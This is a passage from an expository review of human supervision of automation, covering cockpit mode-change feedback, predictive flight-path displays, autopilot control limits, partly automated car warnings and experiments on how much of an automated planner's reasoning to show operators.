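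Whether pilots notice a mode change also depends on whether they expect one. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) draws on a model of attention with four factors: how much something stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how often the viewer expects to find something new, and how valuable the information is. The annunciator does not stand out well, and pilots are less likely to look at it when they do not expect the mode to change, which is when an indirect mode change surprises them.

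Pilots can also look straight at something and not take it in. Mumaw and Billman cite an experiment by Simons and Chabris in which almost half of the viewers following the action in a video failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. They see a similar failure in the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a check before take-off did not reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position. A pilot may also be thinking about a radio message or an upcoming holiday while looking at the display.

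Telling pilots to concentrate harder does little to help them notice mode changes. Mumaw and Billman note that performance on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. Woods and Sarter argue that telling pilots to watch the annunciator closely, or to call out each change, generally fails to redirect their attention when the situation is changing.

### Larger and better placed visual signals

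One remedy is to put the signal where pilots already look. Li and colleagues designed a display that draws a green border around the airspeed, altitude or heading reading affected by a mode change. They tested it on 20 people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience, who watched recordings of a Boeing 777 approach in which the modes changed unexpectedly. With the borders, participants looked at the display more often but more briefly each time, and they rated the task as less mentally demanding.

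Li and colleagues conclude that the borders help pilots identify modes more quickly and accurately. However, the participants were only watching and did not have to fly the aircraft or talk to a controller. Shorter glances may mean that the display was easier to read, but the 747-400 pilots also glanced only briefly at the annunciator, and many of them did not understand what they had seen.

A border shows which reading a change affects, but the pilot still has to know what the new mode does. Rosenkrans describes a more radical redesign that Boeing has proposed. It has only seven modes, and its labels name the aircraft's behaviour, such as "CLIMB" or "LEFT TURN". Pilots would have fewer rules to remember and probably fewer changes to notice. The redesign would require new automation as well as a new display, so it could not be introduced quickly on aircraft already in service.

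### Peripheral vision and touch

Pilots are often looking elsewhere when a mode changes, so another approach is to use signals they can notice without looking directly at them. Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, compared the usual annunciator with a more conspicuous version and with a strip of light across the bottom of both monitors. Instructor pilots on a desktop simulator had to detect mode changes they had not commanded, as well as other events such as nearby traffic, while doing flying tasks of varying difficulty.

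With both new displays, pilots detected more changes and responded faster, and neither display interfered with their other visual tasks more than the existing annunciator did. But the pilots still missed many changes. When they did notice one, they correctly identified which of two kinds it was in all but one of 576 cases, because the signals had different colours.

In a similar simulator experiment, Sklar and Sarter (1999) instead signalled mode changes with small devices that vibrated on the pilot's wrist. Pilots detected nearly all the changes even under the heaviest workload, when they were busy managing the automation, and they reacted faster than with visual signals. They performed no worse on their other tasks. Vibration on the inner wrist meant one kind of change and vibration on the outer wrist meant another. Pilots confused the two in 7 of 168 cases.

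Of the remedies here, vibration has the strongest evidence that it helps people detect more changes. It works wherever the pilot is looking, and pilots rarely need to feel anything else at the wrist while flying. But vibration at two locations can distinguish only two kinds of change, and an airliner has about 25 modes, so it would mainly prompt the pilot to look at the annunciator. That would not have helped the nine pilots who misunderstood "VNAV ALT", because they had already looked. Tests in a desktop simulator also cannot show how well the signal works in turbulence or after months of daily use.

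### Feeling the automation's commands

A control that moves with the automation can continuously indicate the automation's goal. Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie (2024) tested this idea with ten participants in *Embodied Supervision*. A human operator, standing in for the automation, used a joystick to keep a cursor on one of three moving targets, and the operator's target changed from time to time. Each participant acted as supervisor, watching the cursor and the targets and pressing a key to show which target the operator was following.

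The joystick controlled the cursor's speed, so a supervisor could tell from the joystick's position where the cursor was about to go. In Gilbert and colleagues' model, the operator moves the joystick in proportion to the gap between the cursor and the target. The supervisor can therefore estimate the target's position as y + u/K, where y is the cursor's position, u is the joystick's position and K is the strength of the operator's response to a gap. In a simulation, the error of this estimate was about 30 percent smaller than the error from assuming that the cursor was on the target.

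The supervisors did the task under three conditions. In one, they rested a hand on a second joystick, which was linked to the operator's and moved with it.

| Access to the operator's command | Time with the correct target selected | Delay after a switch | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.6% | 0.61 seconds | 1.15 |
| Seeing the joystick move | 84.7% | 0.56 seconds | 1.57 |
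| Feeling the joystick move | 88.3% | 0.49 seconds | 1.45 |

The supervisors did best when they could feel the joystick, but the only significant difference in accuracy was between feeling it and seeing it. The experiment therefore does not show that feeling the command is better than having no access to it. The operator also tracked the target less accurately when the joysticks were linked, which made the supervisors' task harder and may have hidden part of the benefit of feeling the command.

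Participants who could see the joystick said that they ignored it or found it distracting. It showed them the same information that it conveyed by touch in the other condition, so this is a small example of data being available without making the automation observable.

Some cockpits already provide this kind of feedback. The Boeing 777's autothrottle, for example, moves the thrust levers, so a pilot with a hand on them can feel a change of thrust. But the levers give no warning when the automation should act and doesn't. In the Asiana accident, they stayed at idle, so there was no movement for the pilots to notice.

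### Three criteria for better feedback

Woods and Sarter doubted that minor adjustments to the annunciator would improve feedback much. They proposed that new displays should meet three criteria:

- **Highlight transitions.** The display should draw attention to events and changes as well as showing the current state.
- **Point to the future.** It should show what the automation ought to do next, and when.
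- **Form patterns.** Pilots should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining separate items.

Vibration meets only the first criterion. The green border meets the first and partly meets the third, because it links the change to the reading it affects. The map display is Woods and Sarter's main example of what to aim for, because it shows the present situation and the route ahead in one picture. A display of the future vertical path could do the same for climbs and descents, but it is harder to design because it has to relate altitude to position and time.

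In the "VNAV ALT" case, a display that met all three criteria would mark the change as soon as the pilot entered the new altitude. It would also show the aircraft's expected path staying level past the planned descent point. The pilot could then see the problem without remembering how that mode works.

Woods and Sarter derived these criteria from studies of how pilots lose track of automation, not from trials that compared displays. The criteria are a good guide to what to build, but pilots still have to test the resulting display.

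### Nuisance alerts and overload

Vibration works well, but pilots would soon learn that it seldom matters if it signalled every mode change, or even every change made by the automation. On Björklund's flights, signalling every change would have meant about 35 vibrations in roughly an hour. Pilots had caused 59 percent of the changes themselves, so most of the vibrations would have signalled something they had just done. Restricting the signal to changes made by the automation would still leave about 14 per flight, many of them routine, such as levelling off at the assigned altitude.

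It is better to reserve the strongest signals for mode changes that are both important and likely to surprise the pilot. Someone has to decide in advance which changes those are, and a wrong decision leaves the pilot with a weak signal at a critical moment.

False alarms interfere with a pilot's other work even when the pilot recognises them as false. In a dissertation on alerts for conflicts with other traffic, Colcombe found that people using an aid with more false alarms did worse at their other tasks, steering less accurately and remembering less. Sound alerts quickly drew attention to the possible conflict but disrupted whatever the person was doing.

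One proposed solution is an alert that shows how likely a problem is, for example by distinguishing a possible failure from a probable or certain one. Sarter cites research by Sorkin and colleagues in favour of such alerts, which can help busy operators decide whether to interrupt their work. Colcombe, however, found that they did not remove the disadvantage of setting an alarm to go off more readily. These alerts give operators better information, but operators still have to attend to them.

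Another idea is to track the pilot's eyes and strengthen a signal only if the pilot has not looked at it. This would spare attentive pilots many unnecessary alerts. But Sarter points out that it is difficult for the system to determine whether a pilot's way of looking is appropriate to the situation. The system could also count a glance as understanding, as it would have with "VNAV ALT".

Adding a separate alert for each known problem fails because a single fault can set off several alerts at once, as it did on the 737 MAX, and each then makes the others harder to notice and interpret. Testing an alert alone doesn't reveal this problem, even if pilots notice the alert every time. Pilots also have less time to sort through alerts in difficult situations. Woods and Sarter give the example of a sound that plays whenever the automation is trimming the aircraft. It would often sound during normal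 operation, and in an emergency it would be another noise the crew wanted to silence.

They recommend designing feedback for groups of related problems, and testing the strength, timing and level of detail of each signal alongside the other signals that pilots might receive at the same time. For example, one clear picture of the vertical path, rather than three separate alerts, could help pilots notice a missed descent, an unexpected level-off and a missed altitude restriction.

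## Showing what the automation will do next and when it is nearing its limits

A DC-9 had just levelled off at 34,000 feet when the first officer, cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe, knocked the autopilot out of altitude hold and into a climb mode. Light turbulence masked the slow climb, and neither pilot noticed it until an altitude alert went off at 34,250 feet. In a 2007 report to NASA, which Rosenkrans reprints, the captain gave the total deviation as about 300 feet.

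A missed mode change shows up late in the aircraft's behaviour because the deviation must grow large enough to stand out from ordinary movements. But the autopilot's settings determined the DC-9's climb from the first second, so a display that calculated their effects could have shown the climb before the aircraft gained any height.

*Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995) tested whether airline pilots would catch a similar error on a simulated approach to landing. The pilots commanded a mode that holds a chosen angle of descent, but an experimenter triggered Vertical Speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high rate of descent before the aircraft was significantly off its path. (Rosenkrans gives a figure of 11 for what seems to be the same experiment.) An Airbus A320 crashed in France in 1992 after its crew made a similar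 mistake, commanding an abnormally high rate of descent because they believed the autopilot was in a different vertical mode.

### How quickly a late descent becomes steep

Suppose an airliner at the end of its cruise has to descend 25,000 feet at a 3-degree angle. It needs 25,000 feet divided by the tangent of 3 degrees, or about 79 nautical miles. Pilots can estimate this in their heads with the "rule of three", as Etherington, Kramer and colleagues explain in *Increasing Pilot's Understanding of Future Automation State*. The rule allows three nautical miles for every 1,000 feet, or 75 miles here.

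At a ground speed of 450 knots, the aircraft covers 7.5 miles a minute. If the descent starts three minutes late, the aircraft has used 22.5 of its 79 miles. It must lose the same height in the remaining 56.5 miles, which requires a descent angle of about 4.2 degrees.

| Delay | Distance left (nautical miles) | Angle needed | Descent rate (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 3.0° | 2,400 |
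| 1 minute | 71 | 3.3° | 2,600 |
| 3 minutes | 56 | 4.2° | 3,300 |
| 5 minutes | 41 | 5.7° | 4,600 |

Each minute of delay steepens the required descent by more than the one before, because the height to lose stays the same while the remaining distance shrinks. The table also understates the difficulty of starting late, because it assumes a constant speed. An airliner normally has to slow down on the way, and Etherington and colleagues note that modern jets have difficulty slowing down and descending at the same time.

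A crew that learns during the cruise that the aircraft will stay level can correct the setting and fly a normal descent. If the crew finds out only three minutes after the descent should have started, it has to descend 40 percent faster and will probably need the speed brakes.

### Maps and vertical profiles

The moving map has shown pilots their planned route since the first glass cockpits, but a picture of the vertical path came much later. Etherington and colleagues trace the history from 1982, when vertical navigation by flight management system arrived on the Boeing 757 and 767. It gave pilots target vertical speeds and their distance above or below the planned path, but they had to work out for themselves which part of the arrival they were on and whether they could meet the next restriction. In 2003 Boeing offered a vertical situation display for the 737, with a side view of the path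 drawn below the map. The display is now an option on the 777, the 787 and the Airbus A350.

Another report that Rosenkrans reprints shows where a side view could help. A Boeing 757 at 10,000 feet was cleared for its approach but had to stay at or above that altitude until it passed a point called ATANE. The first officer set 6,100 feet on the panel and selected Flight Level Change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the panel altitude regardless of any restrictions on the way. The captain, who was checking the computer's programming and the aircraft's position, caught the error at about 9,400 feet, slightly short of ATANE. A side view would have shown the restriction and the descending aircraft together.

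However, the vertical situation display shows only the plan and the aircraft's current direction of travel, which can mislead while the speed is changing. In an example from Etherington and colleagues, the computer has planned a descent at 290 knots with the engines at idle, then a shallower stretch in which the aircraft slows to 250 knots before crossing a point called CAMRN at 11,000 feet. As the descent begins, air traffic control asks the crew to slow to 250 knots at once.

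The aircraft now flies the shallow stretch first and the steeper one afterwards. This puts it well above the planned path, and the line showing its present direction passes above the restriction at CAMRN. But the two paths are made up of much the same stretches in the opposite order, so they meet again at CAMRN if the crew does nothing. Pilots looking at the standard display almost always extend the speed brakes to return to the planned path, which wastes fuel and gives the passengers a rougher ride.

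### Predicting the path and the next modes

NASA's trajectory prediction system adds a green line showing where the aircraft will actually go in the next five minutes. It calculates the line from the automation's current settings, the limits dialled into the panel, the aircraft's performance and the wind. A green circle marks each place where the mode will change, with a label naming the new mode. If a pilot changes a setting or extends the speed brakes, the line moves immediately, so the pilot can see the effect.

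Etherington and colleagues tested the system with ten airline crews in a full-motion simulator with displays like those of the Boeing 787. When air traffic control asked for the early speed reduction, every pilot without the prediction extended the speed brakes until the aircraft was back on the path. Pilots with the prediction could see that they would meet both the speed and altitude restrictions without the brakes. Leaving the brakes retracted saved 500 pounds of fuel over an 8,000-foot descent. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, where scores above 80.3 count as excellent, the averages for the two pilot roles were 81.5 and 85.

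Most of the other results are also ratings, and none of the experiment's failures was meant to test the prediction. The experiment therefore shows that pilots liked the system and made better use of the descent, but not that they caught more automation surprises. More worryingly, many pilots quickly forgot about the display when their workload rose, and went back to using the speed brakes. Etherington and colleagues expect training and daily use to solve this problem, but the five-minute forecast can't help pilots who don't look at it. Woods and Sarter describe a general reason for the problem, which they call the escalation principle. The more trouble there is, the more information people have to process, so any extra work a display requires comes when they are least able to do it.

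In an older and smaller experiment, Vakil's *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (1996) tested whether pilots noticed problems sooner with a side-view display that also named the current mode and the modes expected to follow. The software extended the aircraft's present path in a straight line until it met a target, such as the panel altitude, then continued the line under the rules of the mode that would take over there. It also used the aircraft's acceleration to predict when the speed would reach a limit. In one of Vakil's examples, an aircraft climbs too steeply and loses speed, and the display marks the coming switch to a mode that protects against low speed. This switch is nearly the same as the change from Vertical Speed to Level Change that surprised so many 737-300 pilots.

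Eight airline pilots watched simulated flights while the researcher flew. Whenever they thought something was wrong, they pressed a button and explained the problem. Each pilot saw each kind of problem twice, once with the new display and once without, in different surroundings so that the second instance was hard to recognise. A third of the scenarios contained no problem, and a side task kept the pilots busy.

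In one scenario, air traffic control asked for an urgent descent, which had to be so steep that the aircraft approached its maximum speed. The automation then switched to a protective mode, which made the descent too shallow to meet an altitude restriction. Pilots reported the problem an average of 40.3 seconds sooner with the display, a difference that was statistically significant at the 95 percent level. In another scenario, the ground transmitter guiding the aircraft to the runway failed, and the autopilot began holding its current rate of descent, on a path that ended short of the runway. Pilots noticed this 17.2 seconds sooner with the display, but the difference was significant only at the 80 percent level, so it could more easily be chance.

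The display did not help where another instrument already showed the relevant information explicitly. This suggests that it worked by supplying missing information, not by making pilots more alert in general. Vakil acknowledges that the volunteers may have been unusually interested in new technology. They were also watching a flight rather than flying one themselves. Even so, forty seconds' notice is very useful when air traffic control has asked for something the aircraft cannot do.

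### Listing the coming mode changes

A picture of the path shows what the aircraft will do, but the reason may still be obscure. The mode annunciator's row of armed modes is a rudimentary list of what comes next. It names the modes that are waiting without showing what will trigger them or when, and an automatic protection that nobody has armed may not appear at all. A fuller list for a climb in Vertical Speed mode might look like this invented example:

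| Next change | Trigger | Expected, if nothing else changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level Change | Airspeed falls another 8 knots | In 40 seconds | Nose drops and climb slows |
| Altitude capture | Aircraft comes close to 31,000 feet | In 3 minutes | Aircraft begins to level off |
| Altitude hold | Aircraft reaches 31,000 feet | In 4 minutes | Aircraft flies level |

The first row gives the pilot 40 seconds to ask for a gentler climb. If the row stays on the screen after the change, the pilot can also use it to see why the automation acted. The later rows depend on the first because a slower climb takes longer to reach 31,000 feet. The software therefore has to recalculate the whole list whenever something changes.

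A list like this can easily become too long. One pilot in the NASA experiment saw no reason to mark altitude capture and altitude hold separately, since the aircraft levels off either way. A designer could merge those two rows if the pilot never needs to act differently in the two modes. But the distinction mattered a great deal on the autopilot whose capture phase led to unlimited climbs.

### What's Next Diagrams

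Airliners have several automated systems that affect one another, so predicting each one separately is not enough. In 2025 Woods proposed What's Next Diagrams to help people anticipate what a group of automated systems or software agents will do, given the other events and activities under way. The proposal combines software that calculates the coming activities with a way of drawing them. Woods distinguishes "local-out" from "regional-around" perspectives, apparently meaning a view outwards from one point in the system and a view of everything in its neighbourhood. The period that matters also changes as events speed up or slow down.

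For the Asiana approach to San Francisco, a useful diagram would have had to combine the states of the autothrottle, its wake-up feature and the flight directors. The crew most needed to know that the autothrottle would not correct the falling airspeed. A list of coming mode changes would have omitted this, but a prediction of airspeed falling through 137 knots without correction would have shown it.

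The idea is at an early stage. Woods writes that there are custom examples but no tools that scale, and links to an online demonstration. No published experiment seems to have compared operators' work with and without the diagrams. The case for them is based on theory and on the results for simpler displays such as Vakil's.

False data are a problem for any predictive display. Woods repeats the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1950 warning about literal-minded machines, whose actions suit their model of the world even when the world is different. A prediction based on the same model can be wrong about where the aircraft will go but still right about what the automation will do, because the automation is acting on the same false data. On the 737 MAX, for example, a display that used the faulty angle-of-attack reading could have correctly predicted that MCAS would push the nose down again in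 five seconds. The crew of the Lion Air flight would have learned which system to disconnect, even though the display had no information about the sensor's failure.

### When compensation hides the trouble

An autopilot that corrects a growing disturbance can hide it until no control is left. Wiener saw this danger in the case of a Boeing 747 whose automation masked a failing engine. Donald Norman made it central to his 1990 argument that the problem with automation was poor feedback, not automation itself. The danger can arise even when nothing is wrong with the aircraft.

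In 1979 an Aeromexico DC-10 stalled over Luxembourg while climbing. The NTSB's report, which Rosenkrans quotes, traces the stall to a change of mode. The captain may have pulled the autothrottle's speed knob as well as turning it when he set 320 knots. This would have switched the autothrottle from holding engine power to holding airspeed. The autopilot, which had been holding airspeed by raising or lowering the nose, would then have automatically reverted to holding the rate of climb.

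At higher altitude, the engines could not sustain that rate of climb. The autopilot kept increasing the wing's angle to the air to maintain it, until the aircraft exceeded its limits and stalled. While this worked, the rate of climb looked right, and the crew could have seen the trouble only in other readings, such as the airspeed. The 737-300's surprising change to Level Change prevents this kind of stall.

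Taking over from an autopilot at its limit is also hard because the pilot must immediately supply the autopilot's correction without having felt it grow. Suppose ice has built up on one wing, and the autopilot is holding the controls well over to one side to keep the aircraft level. If it disconnects, that correction disappears at once and the aircraft starts to roll. Woods and Sarter call this a bumpy transfer of control. Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen accidents and incidents and, according to Woods's summary, also found that difficulties in managing the automation can result in "bumpy, large, and late transfers of control".

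Woods and Sarter compare the autopilot with a human colleague. A first officer flying by hand would mention that it was taking more and more effort to keep the wings level. The captain might also see the first officer working the controls and ask about it. With an autopilot, the captain gets neither cue unless someone designs a substitute.

A designer could instead limit how much the autopilot may correct, so that it disconnects while the disturbance is still small. Handovers would be gentler but more frequent, and many would happen in ordinary turbulence that the autopilot could have handled. Better feedback lets the crew benefit from the autopilot's full range of correction without being surprised when it reaches its limit.

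### Why one threshold is not enough

The simplest feedback is an alarm that sounds when the autopilot has used a certain share of its available control. Woods and Sarter report that designers often set such thresholds too early or too late. No single setting works, because the time left after the alarm depends on how fast the autopilot's use of control is rising. If it is using u percent of its control, and this is rising by r percentage points a minute, it will reach its limit in (100 − u)/r minutes.

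Suppose the alarm sounds when the automation is using 80 percent of the available control. If ice is building up slowly and r is 2 percent per minute, the crew has ten minutes before the limit and may well regard the alarm as a nuisance. If an engine fails and r is 60 percent per minute, they have 20 seconds. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent gives them 50 seconds' warning after an engine failure, but it also gives them 25 minutes' warning of the ice and sets off the alarm whenever countering a gust briefly takes half the available control.

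An alarm based on the time remaining would handle the ice and the engine failure more sensibly. But r fluctuates in turbulence, and averaging out the fluctuations takes time, which delays the alarm when an engine failure requires a quick one. The amount of control the autopilot normally uses also depends on the conditions, so using 40 percent of what it has may be routine in rough air but a sign of trouble in smooth air.

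Woods and Sarter therefore recommend feedback that changes gradually or in stages as the trouble grows. They want the crew to know when the automation is having difficulty, when it is taking extreme action or moving towards its limit, and when two systems are competing for the same control surface. For the icy wing, the stages might be:

| Situation | Feedback |
|---|---|
| The autopilot is using much more control than usual for the conditions | A quiet mark beside the bank reading shows how far, and in which direction, it is holding the controls |
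| It will reach its limit within a few minutes | A message names the correction and shows how much control is left |
| It will reach its limit within a minute | A sound and an instruction to take hold of the controls before disconnecting the autopilot |

The designer can set the first stage to trigger early because it doesn't interrupt anybody. The last stage interrupts the crew but should be rare. In a sudden failure the system goes straight to the last stage, and the crew gets little warning whatever the design. These stages are only a starting point, and Woods and Sarter would have designers use crew performance data to adjust the timing and strength of each signal.

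The FAA already asks manufacturers to consider something like the last stage. Rosenkrans explains that its guidance suggests a sound may be necessary when the autopilot is holding a sustained correction for an unusual condition or is close to its limits. Specialists call such alerts "bark before bite". They let the pilot disconnect the autopilot before it disconnects itself because of ice, unbalanced fuel or uneven thrust.

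### Showing the margin continuously

A display can also show the remaining margin without using a threshold. Woods calls the room a system still has to respond its "capacity for maneuver" and argues that people and machines should adapt before it runs out. *Design and Evaluation of Vertical Situation Display Reflecting Aircraft Configuration Changes* (van Geel, Borst and colleagues, 2025) describes a display that applies a related idea to aircraft approaching a runway. The display draws a shape representing the combinations of speed and climb or descent that the aircraft can sustain. An arrow shows the aircraft's present motion, and the closer its tip is to the edge of the shape, the closer the aircraft is to a limit. Dashed outlines show how the shape would change if the pilot extended the flaps or the landing gear.

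Sixteen pilots flew simulated approaches and go-arounds by hand, using this display and a plainer side view. In one run with each display, the flaps or landing gear failed to move when the pilot selected them. Pilots diagnosed 12 of the 16 failures with the new display and 8 of 16 with the plainer one. Several said they had learned how the shape should move, so they started looking for a fault when it didn't.

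Five pilots diagnosed the failure only with the new display, and one did so only with the plainer display. If the two displays were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22 percent of the time. The result is encouraging, but another experiment of the same size could easily favor the plainer display.

The evidence that the display changed how pilots flew was firmer. They kept a larger speed margin and spent less time below the recommended minimum speed, but followed their target speeds less accurately. Van Geel and colleagues think the conspicuous edges drew the pilots' attention from the targets to the limits. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the limits or the targets matter more at the time. Workload ratings after each run did not differ. Two pilots disliked the display because it made the situation look more complicated.

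Pilots may rate a display favourably even when it does not improve their performance. In a test with 12 airline pilots, an earlier display from the same line of research lowered their reported workload and made them feel more aware of the situation, but their performance did not improve and they took longer to react.

### Partly automated cars

Many more people now supervise automation in cars than in cockpits, and most of these drivers have no special training. A car with "partial automation", or Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International, steers and controls its speed, but the driver must still watch the road, respond to hazards and take over whenever necessary. At Level 3, the car also monitors the road under certain conditions, and issues a takeover request when the driver must resume driving.

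Drivers can easily be confused about who is in control. Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, collected the instructions for seven manufacturers' Level 2 systems of about 2017. Several told drivers to be "in control" or "responsible", although the system is meant to do the controlling. The car's behaviour does little to correct a misunderstanding. On a clear, straight road, it looks the same whether or not the software would detect a stopped lorry ahead. If the steering assistance drops out, the car may stay in its lane for several seconds before drifting.

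Manufacturers have mostly tried to keep drivers attentive with warnings. Tesla's system had the most warning stages of the seven systems, all following an initial message to hold the steering wheel. Cabrall and colleagues estimated the timings from owners' videos, and the software has probably changed since. The distances below assume a steady 70 miles an hour.

| Time after first message | Added signal | Distance travelled |
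|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | The edge of the instrument display pulses white | 60 metres |
| 15 seconds | One pair of beeps | 470 metres |
| 25 seconds | Two pairs of beeps | 780 metres |
| 30 seconds | Red message and continual beeping; the car gradually slows and withdraws automatic steering for the rest of the drive | 940 metres |
| 37 seconds | Hazard lights | Just over 1 kilometre |

These stages resemble the ones that Woods and Sarter recommend for automation near its limits, but they begin when the driver seems inattentive, regardless of how well the car is driving. A driver who holds the wheel may get no warning as the car approaches a road layout that its software cannot handle. Most of the manufacturers judged attention from the steering wheel or the car's position in its lane, so a daydreaming driver with both hands on the wheel could still count as attentive. Only Cadillac used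 a camera facing the driver.

The other manufacturers used fewer stages. Cadillac and Audi had more than one stage beyond the first warning, BMW and Mercedes-Benz had one, and Volvo had none. Infiniti's system did not appear to react to an inattentive driver.

A takeover request does signal that the car is near its limits, but only when a single threshold is crossed, so it has the same weakness as an autopilot alarm. The driver has to notice the request, look at the road, work out what is happening and then act. At 70 miles an hour, the car travels 31 metres for each second this takes. A request early enough for a distracted driver may come before the software can reliably determine that it needs help, but delaying the request until then leaves the driver less time to respond.

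A continuous display of the car's confidence would give drivers some notice before a request to take over. The software would estimate how reliably it was detecting lane markings or other traffic, and drivers would see the estimate fall as the markings faded or the rain got heavier. This could prompt them to look up and put their hands on the wheel while the car was still steering safely. But the estimate depends on the same sensors and software as the driving, so if the software has not detected an obstacle, the estimate may stay high until the collision. Drivers might also take a high reading as permission to look away, although Level 2 requires them to watch the road at all times. A designer would have to test for both problems in the road conditions the software handles worst.

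Alternatively, manufacturers could avoid asking people to supervise a car that drives itself most of the time. This is the first of six solutions that Cabrall and colleagues propose, but fewer than about 5 percent of the studies they surveyed on keeping supervisors attentive recommended anything similar. Around 70 percent or more recommended supporting the supervisor's thinking, or making better use of information from the task and surroundings. These figures reflect what researchers have worked on, not which solution works best, and people who study how to support supervisors are unlikely to recommend eliminating the role.

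## Deciding how much of the automation's reasoning to show

A supervisor who can see what the automation is about to do still has to decide whether to let it, and that decision often depends on the automation's reason for doing it. If a navigation program proposes a strange detour, the driver will want to know whether the cause is a closed road or an out-of-date map. But reasons take time to read, and a plausible one may persuade people to accept a mistake. Designers therefore have to choose which reasons to show and when.

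Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which software recommends a plan and a person accepts or rejects it. These decisions are easy to score, but they are simpler than a pilot's because nothing happens until the person answers.

### Three levels of transparency

Many of these experiments follow a model from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out three levels of information that an "agent", here a robot or program with some independence, should give its operator. It adapts the levels from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the parts of a situation, understands what they mean together and predicts what will happen next.

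| Level | What the supervisor learns | Example of a screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The present state, the goal and the proposed action | A map shows the proposed route as a dashed line, which becomes solid when the operator approves it |
| 2 | The reasons, including the constraints on the plan | Larger vehicle icons mean an earlier arrival, and more solid ones mean better equipment for the task |
| 3 | The predicted outcome and how uncertain it is | One solid and one half-transparent red block mean that the plan will use some of the robot's resources and may use more |

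Chen and colleagues describe the first two screens, which come from prototype controls for unmanned vehicles. At the second level, the nearest vehicle's icon is large but faint, so an operator can see at a glance why the software passed over that vehicle. Selkowitz and colleagues used the third screen in an experiment with a simulated robot that accompanies soldiers. Bhaskara (2017) describes that screen in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence research organisation.

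The model's levels roughly match Wiener's questions about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added the question of how it got into its present state, which has no level of its own. A designer who relied on the model alone could easily leave out the history of recent changes.

Chen and colleagues suggest that showing the proposed action and its predicted outcome, rather than all three levels, may be enough when time is short. Bhaskara points out that nobody had tested this suggestion.

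They also expected that more information would give the operator more to read and process, though software can offset some of that work by calculating the outcomes. They did not expect transparency always to increase trust, because an operator who sees more of an unreliable system ought to trust it less. By their standard, a good display leads people to accept correct advice and reject wrong advice.

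### Planning missions for unmanned vehicles

Mercado and colleagues tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle. For each mission, the software proposed Plan A as the first choice and Plan B as an alternative. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of the eight, outside information, such as intelligence reports or the commander's intentions, made Plan A the wrong choice.

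The simplest display showed only the plans. A second added the reasons for them, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart whose wedges represented factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also marked what was uncertain, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports the acceptance and rejection rates for the two fuller displays and their gains over the simplest one, and the rest of this table is calculated from those figures.

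| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Correct decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have scored 63 percent, so participants with the plainest display did only slightly better. The reasons helped both when the advice was right and when it was wrong. The uncertainty information made almost no difference when the advice was right, but it cut acceptance of wrong advice from 33 percent to 19 percent. Neither response time nor workload rose.

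This is the most encouraging of the experiments, probably in part because the software was wrong often enough to give participants good reason to stay suspicious. It probably also helped that the supporting information on the screen was always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong. Participants had to notice that the reasons left out something they had learned elsewhere, rather than find a mistake in them.

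### When the explanation contains the mistake

A more recent trial, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), set that harder task. The 131 students each did 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds in each mission to choose between two vehicles. The software's advice was wrong a quarter of the time, and the students knew in advance that it was only "reasonably reliable". They did half the missions with a sparse display and half with a fuller one.

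The fuller display had bar graphs of each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. It also showed how much the software had added or subtracted for conditions such as rain. When the advice was wrong, the software had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect, so the graphs had a missing symbol or a wrong number. To find the mistake, a student had to compare the graphs with the map and the list of alerts. A mistake did not prove that the recommendation was wrong, because the researchers had put harmless mistakes into some of the correct recommendations.

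With the fuller display, the students accepted more of the correct advice but did not reject more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, found the work easier and trusted the software more.

The trial reports that the fuller display improved "sensitivity", the ability to tell good advice from bad, and also increased the students' bias towards agreeing. These sound like separate effects, one good and one bad, but both follow from the same change. Let H be the share of correct advice that people accept, and F the share of wrong advice that they accept. The standard measures are:

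sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and a negative c means a tendency to agree. If H rises while F stays the same, d′ goes up and c goes down. The students had become better at accepting good advice, but they still accepted wrong advice as often as before.

A fuller display did cause harm in a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the trial cites. People with more transparent software rejected less of its wrong advice and became worse at telling good advice from bad. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), also cited in the trial, told people beforehand how reliable the software was. A fuller display helped people reject wrong advice when they knew reliability was low, but not when they knew it was high. Gegoff and colleagues suspected that people in the high-reliability case had not examined the display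 closely.

### Confidence ratings

About half of the students in the 2024 trial also saw a confidence rating with each recommendation, either "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90 or 60 percent. The ratings did not improve their decisions overall. When the rating was "somewhat" confident, the students took longer and rejected more of both the correct and the wrong advice.

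Advice that is right 60 percent of the time is still worth following unless the person has a better way to decide. A person who rejects more of it without a good way to check it will not make better decisions.

In an earlier experiment on pilots' decisions about aircraft icing (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), low-confidence advice was right only 25 percent of the time. Pilots who saw the confidence level followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability. Some who saw it rejected all low-confidence advice, which was a good strategy at those odds, although it meant rejecting the quarter of it that was correct. A confidence rating is most useful when a low value changes the best decision or prompts an effective check.

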